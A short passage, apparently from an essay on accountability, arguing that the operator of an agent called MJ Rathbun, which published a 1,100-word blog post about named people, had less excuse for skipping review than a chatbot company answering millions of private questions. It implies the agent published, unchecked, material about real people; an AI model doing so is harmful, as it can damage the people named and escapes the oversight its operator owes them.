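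An operator who lets an agent publish articles about named people has a weaker excuse for not checking its output than a company whose chatbot answers millions of private questions. No company could read all those answers before its users do, but MJ Rathbun's operator only had to read a 1,100-word blog post.
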